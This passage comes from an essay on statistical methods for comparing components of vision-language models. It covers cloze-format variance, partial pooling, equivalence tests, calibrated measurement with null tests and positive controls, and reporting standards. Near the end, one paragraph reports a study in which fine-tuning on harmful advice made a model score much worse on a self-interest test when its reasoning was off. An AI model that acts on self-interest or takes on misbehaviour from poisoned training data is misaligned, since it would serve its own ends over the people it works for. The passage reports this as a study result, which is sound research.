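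**Cloze format.** In a normal multiple-choice test, the model chooses an option's letter. In cloze format, researchers calculate how probable the model finds the text of each option directly after the question, and take the most probable one as its answer. SR tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the SD across training runs, in points, including the normal-format values from both of SR's tables where they differ:

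| Benchmark | SD, normal format (main table) | SD, normal format (cloze comparison) | SD, cloze | Mean score, normal to cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random objects | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 88.0 → 87.2 |
| POPE, frequent objects | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| POPE, adversarial objects | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 83.0 → 84.3 |
| ScienceQA | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 69.7 → 69.3 |
| SEED-Bench | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 66.4 → 48.6 |
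| TextVQA | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 58.3 → 27.4 |
| V* | – | 1.63 | 1.26 | 37.0 → 48.0 |
| MMMU | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 31.7 → 28.5 |

SR concludes that cloze format reduces variation on most benchmarks. For POPE and ScienceQA, that conclusion depends on using the normal-format SDs in the comparison table, which are higher than those in SR's main results. Compared with the main results, cloze format leaves the SD on these two benchmarks almost unchanged. The 18-point drop on SEED-Bench suggests that cloze format also changes what some tests measure. A lower SD helps a component study only if the differences between components don't shrink with it, which SR did not test.

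### Partial pooling

When a study compares many encoders, the one with the highest score has probably benefited from luck. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average of the group:

pooled estimate = group mean + τ²/(τ² + SE²) × (encoder's estimate − group mean)

Here τ is the SD of the encoders' true effects. If the SE is large compared with τ, the observed differences are mostly noise and the estimates change a lot.

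For example, suppose the estimates for eight encoders have an SD of 1 point, and each has an SE of 0.6. The observed variance is the true variance plus the noise, so τ² is about 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and partial pooling multiplies each encoder's deviation from the mean by 0.64. An encoder that scored 1.5 points above the mean gets a pooled estimate 0.96 points above it. The POPE means of the eight ViT-L encoders in Yang and colleagues' grid vary less than the residual variation alone would predict, so the estimate of τ² is zero and partial pooling gives all eight the same score.

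Partial pooling assumes that the errors are independent, that the true effects follow a roughly normal distribution and that nothing known beforehand sets one encoder apart. A small encoder from 2021 does not belong in the same group as seven recent large ones, because pooling would make it look better than it is. The method also needs enough choices to estimate τ. With two or three backbones, the result depends almost entirely on what researchers assume about τ, so they may as well report the unpooled estimates with their intervals.

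### Showing that a component does not matter

A non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small. To claim that two projectors are equivalent, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter in each direction. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out differences that large. With a 5% test on each side, researchers can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between these two limits.

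Suppose a difference of less than 0.5 points on POPE would not affect the choice of projector. In the 16-run study, the main effect has an SE of 0.15 points on one fixed set of questions, and its 90% interval extends 0.28 points either side of the estimate. (The multiplier is 1.86 with eight degrees of freedom.) Three possible results are:

| Estimated effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
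| 0.1 | −0.18 to 0.38 | Equivalent within ±0.5 points |
| 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.58 | Undetermined |
| 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.18 | Different |

The 0.3-point estimate is undetermined because its 95% interval includes zero and its 90% interval extends beyond the 0.5-point equivalence limit. If the projectors truly have the same effect, the study has about an 85% chance of showing equivalence. If their effects differ by 0.25 points, half the limit, that chance falls to about 42%.

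If the result is meant to generalize to similar questions about other photographs, the standard error is 0.54 points, and the 90% interval is too wide to fit within the equivalence limits whatever the estimate. One POPE set would give 80% power only if the limits were at least about ±1.6 points. Limits of ±0.5 points would require about 45,000 questions, even with 32 runs.

Equivalence on average also does not rule out interactions. In the 16-run study, the 90% interval for a two-way interaction extends 0.56 points either side of the estimate, so the study can't show that the projector's effect is equally small with both backbones.

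An insensitive test, such as one scored by a judge with a low Youden's J, can make different components look equivalent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, guards against this by checking the whole measurement against known answers. The study tested methods that make text models cheaper to run. A language model rated answers to 220 prompts from 1 to 7, and Kaplan compared each altered model's rating with the average of two answers from the original model. The design has three safeguards:

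- **Null tests.** The two sets of answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B differed by −0.05 points (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). A second test used a faster way of generating text that, in theory, leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. It gave +0.05 points (−0.06 to +0.16), and during development it exposed two software faults.
- **Positive controls.** Two versions that skip some of the model's layers had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work. The new study found losses of 1.07 and 1.67, so it detected both in the right order, although they were larger than predicted.
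- **Equivalence limits.** Kaplan set limits of ±0.3 points before the experiment. Storing the model's weights with 4 bits instead of 16 changed the rating by +0.01 points (−0.10 to +0.12), which counts as equivalent. With 3 bits, the rating fell by 0.70.

Kaplan's abstract overstates one result by describing the 4-bit model as indistinguishable from the original within ±0.3 points on Chinese prompts too. With only 40 of these prompts, the 95% interval runs from −0.42 to +0.10, and the 90% interval would also extend beyond −0.3. The paper's results table correctly leaves this comparison undetermined.

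A component study would need a stricter null test, because both sets of original answers came from the same trained model. Researchers could train one cell several times, divide the runs into two groups as if they had different encoders, and check that the analysis finds no difference. For a positive control, they could use a model with a known handicap. When SR trained LLaVA-1.5-7B without images, its F1 on POPE's random set fell from 87.3% to 68.0%. Replacing the usual grid of image vectors with a single vector lowered F1 by 1.6 points on that set and by 8.0 on the adversarial set. The single-vector model is therefore a better check for small effects.

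Kaplan's later work on harmful training data applies a similar method to safety, but does not fix its equivalence limits before the measurements. Instead, it reports the narrowest range around zero that contains each 90% interval, so that readers can apply their own limits. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice in the test of self-interest, but with reasoning off it was 30 points worse. An equivalence claim should therefore specify the settings under which it was tested.

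### What a report should state

To let readers recompute the uncertainty, a report should give:

- every cell and its number of training runs, including failed and discarded runs
- what differed between runs of the same cell: the seed, the data order, the first stage or only the hardware
- the score of every run on every benchmark, not just means
- item-level scores, with labels for the run, the item and its photograph
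- the number of answers per item, the prompts and the decoding settings
- the judge's version and instructions, and its sensitivity and specificity for each component choice
- the formula or model behind each SE, its degrees of freedom and the noise terms it includes
- whether each claim covers only these items or similar ones too
- all the comparisons made, and any equivalence limits, with a note of which were fixed before the scores were known
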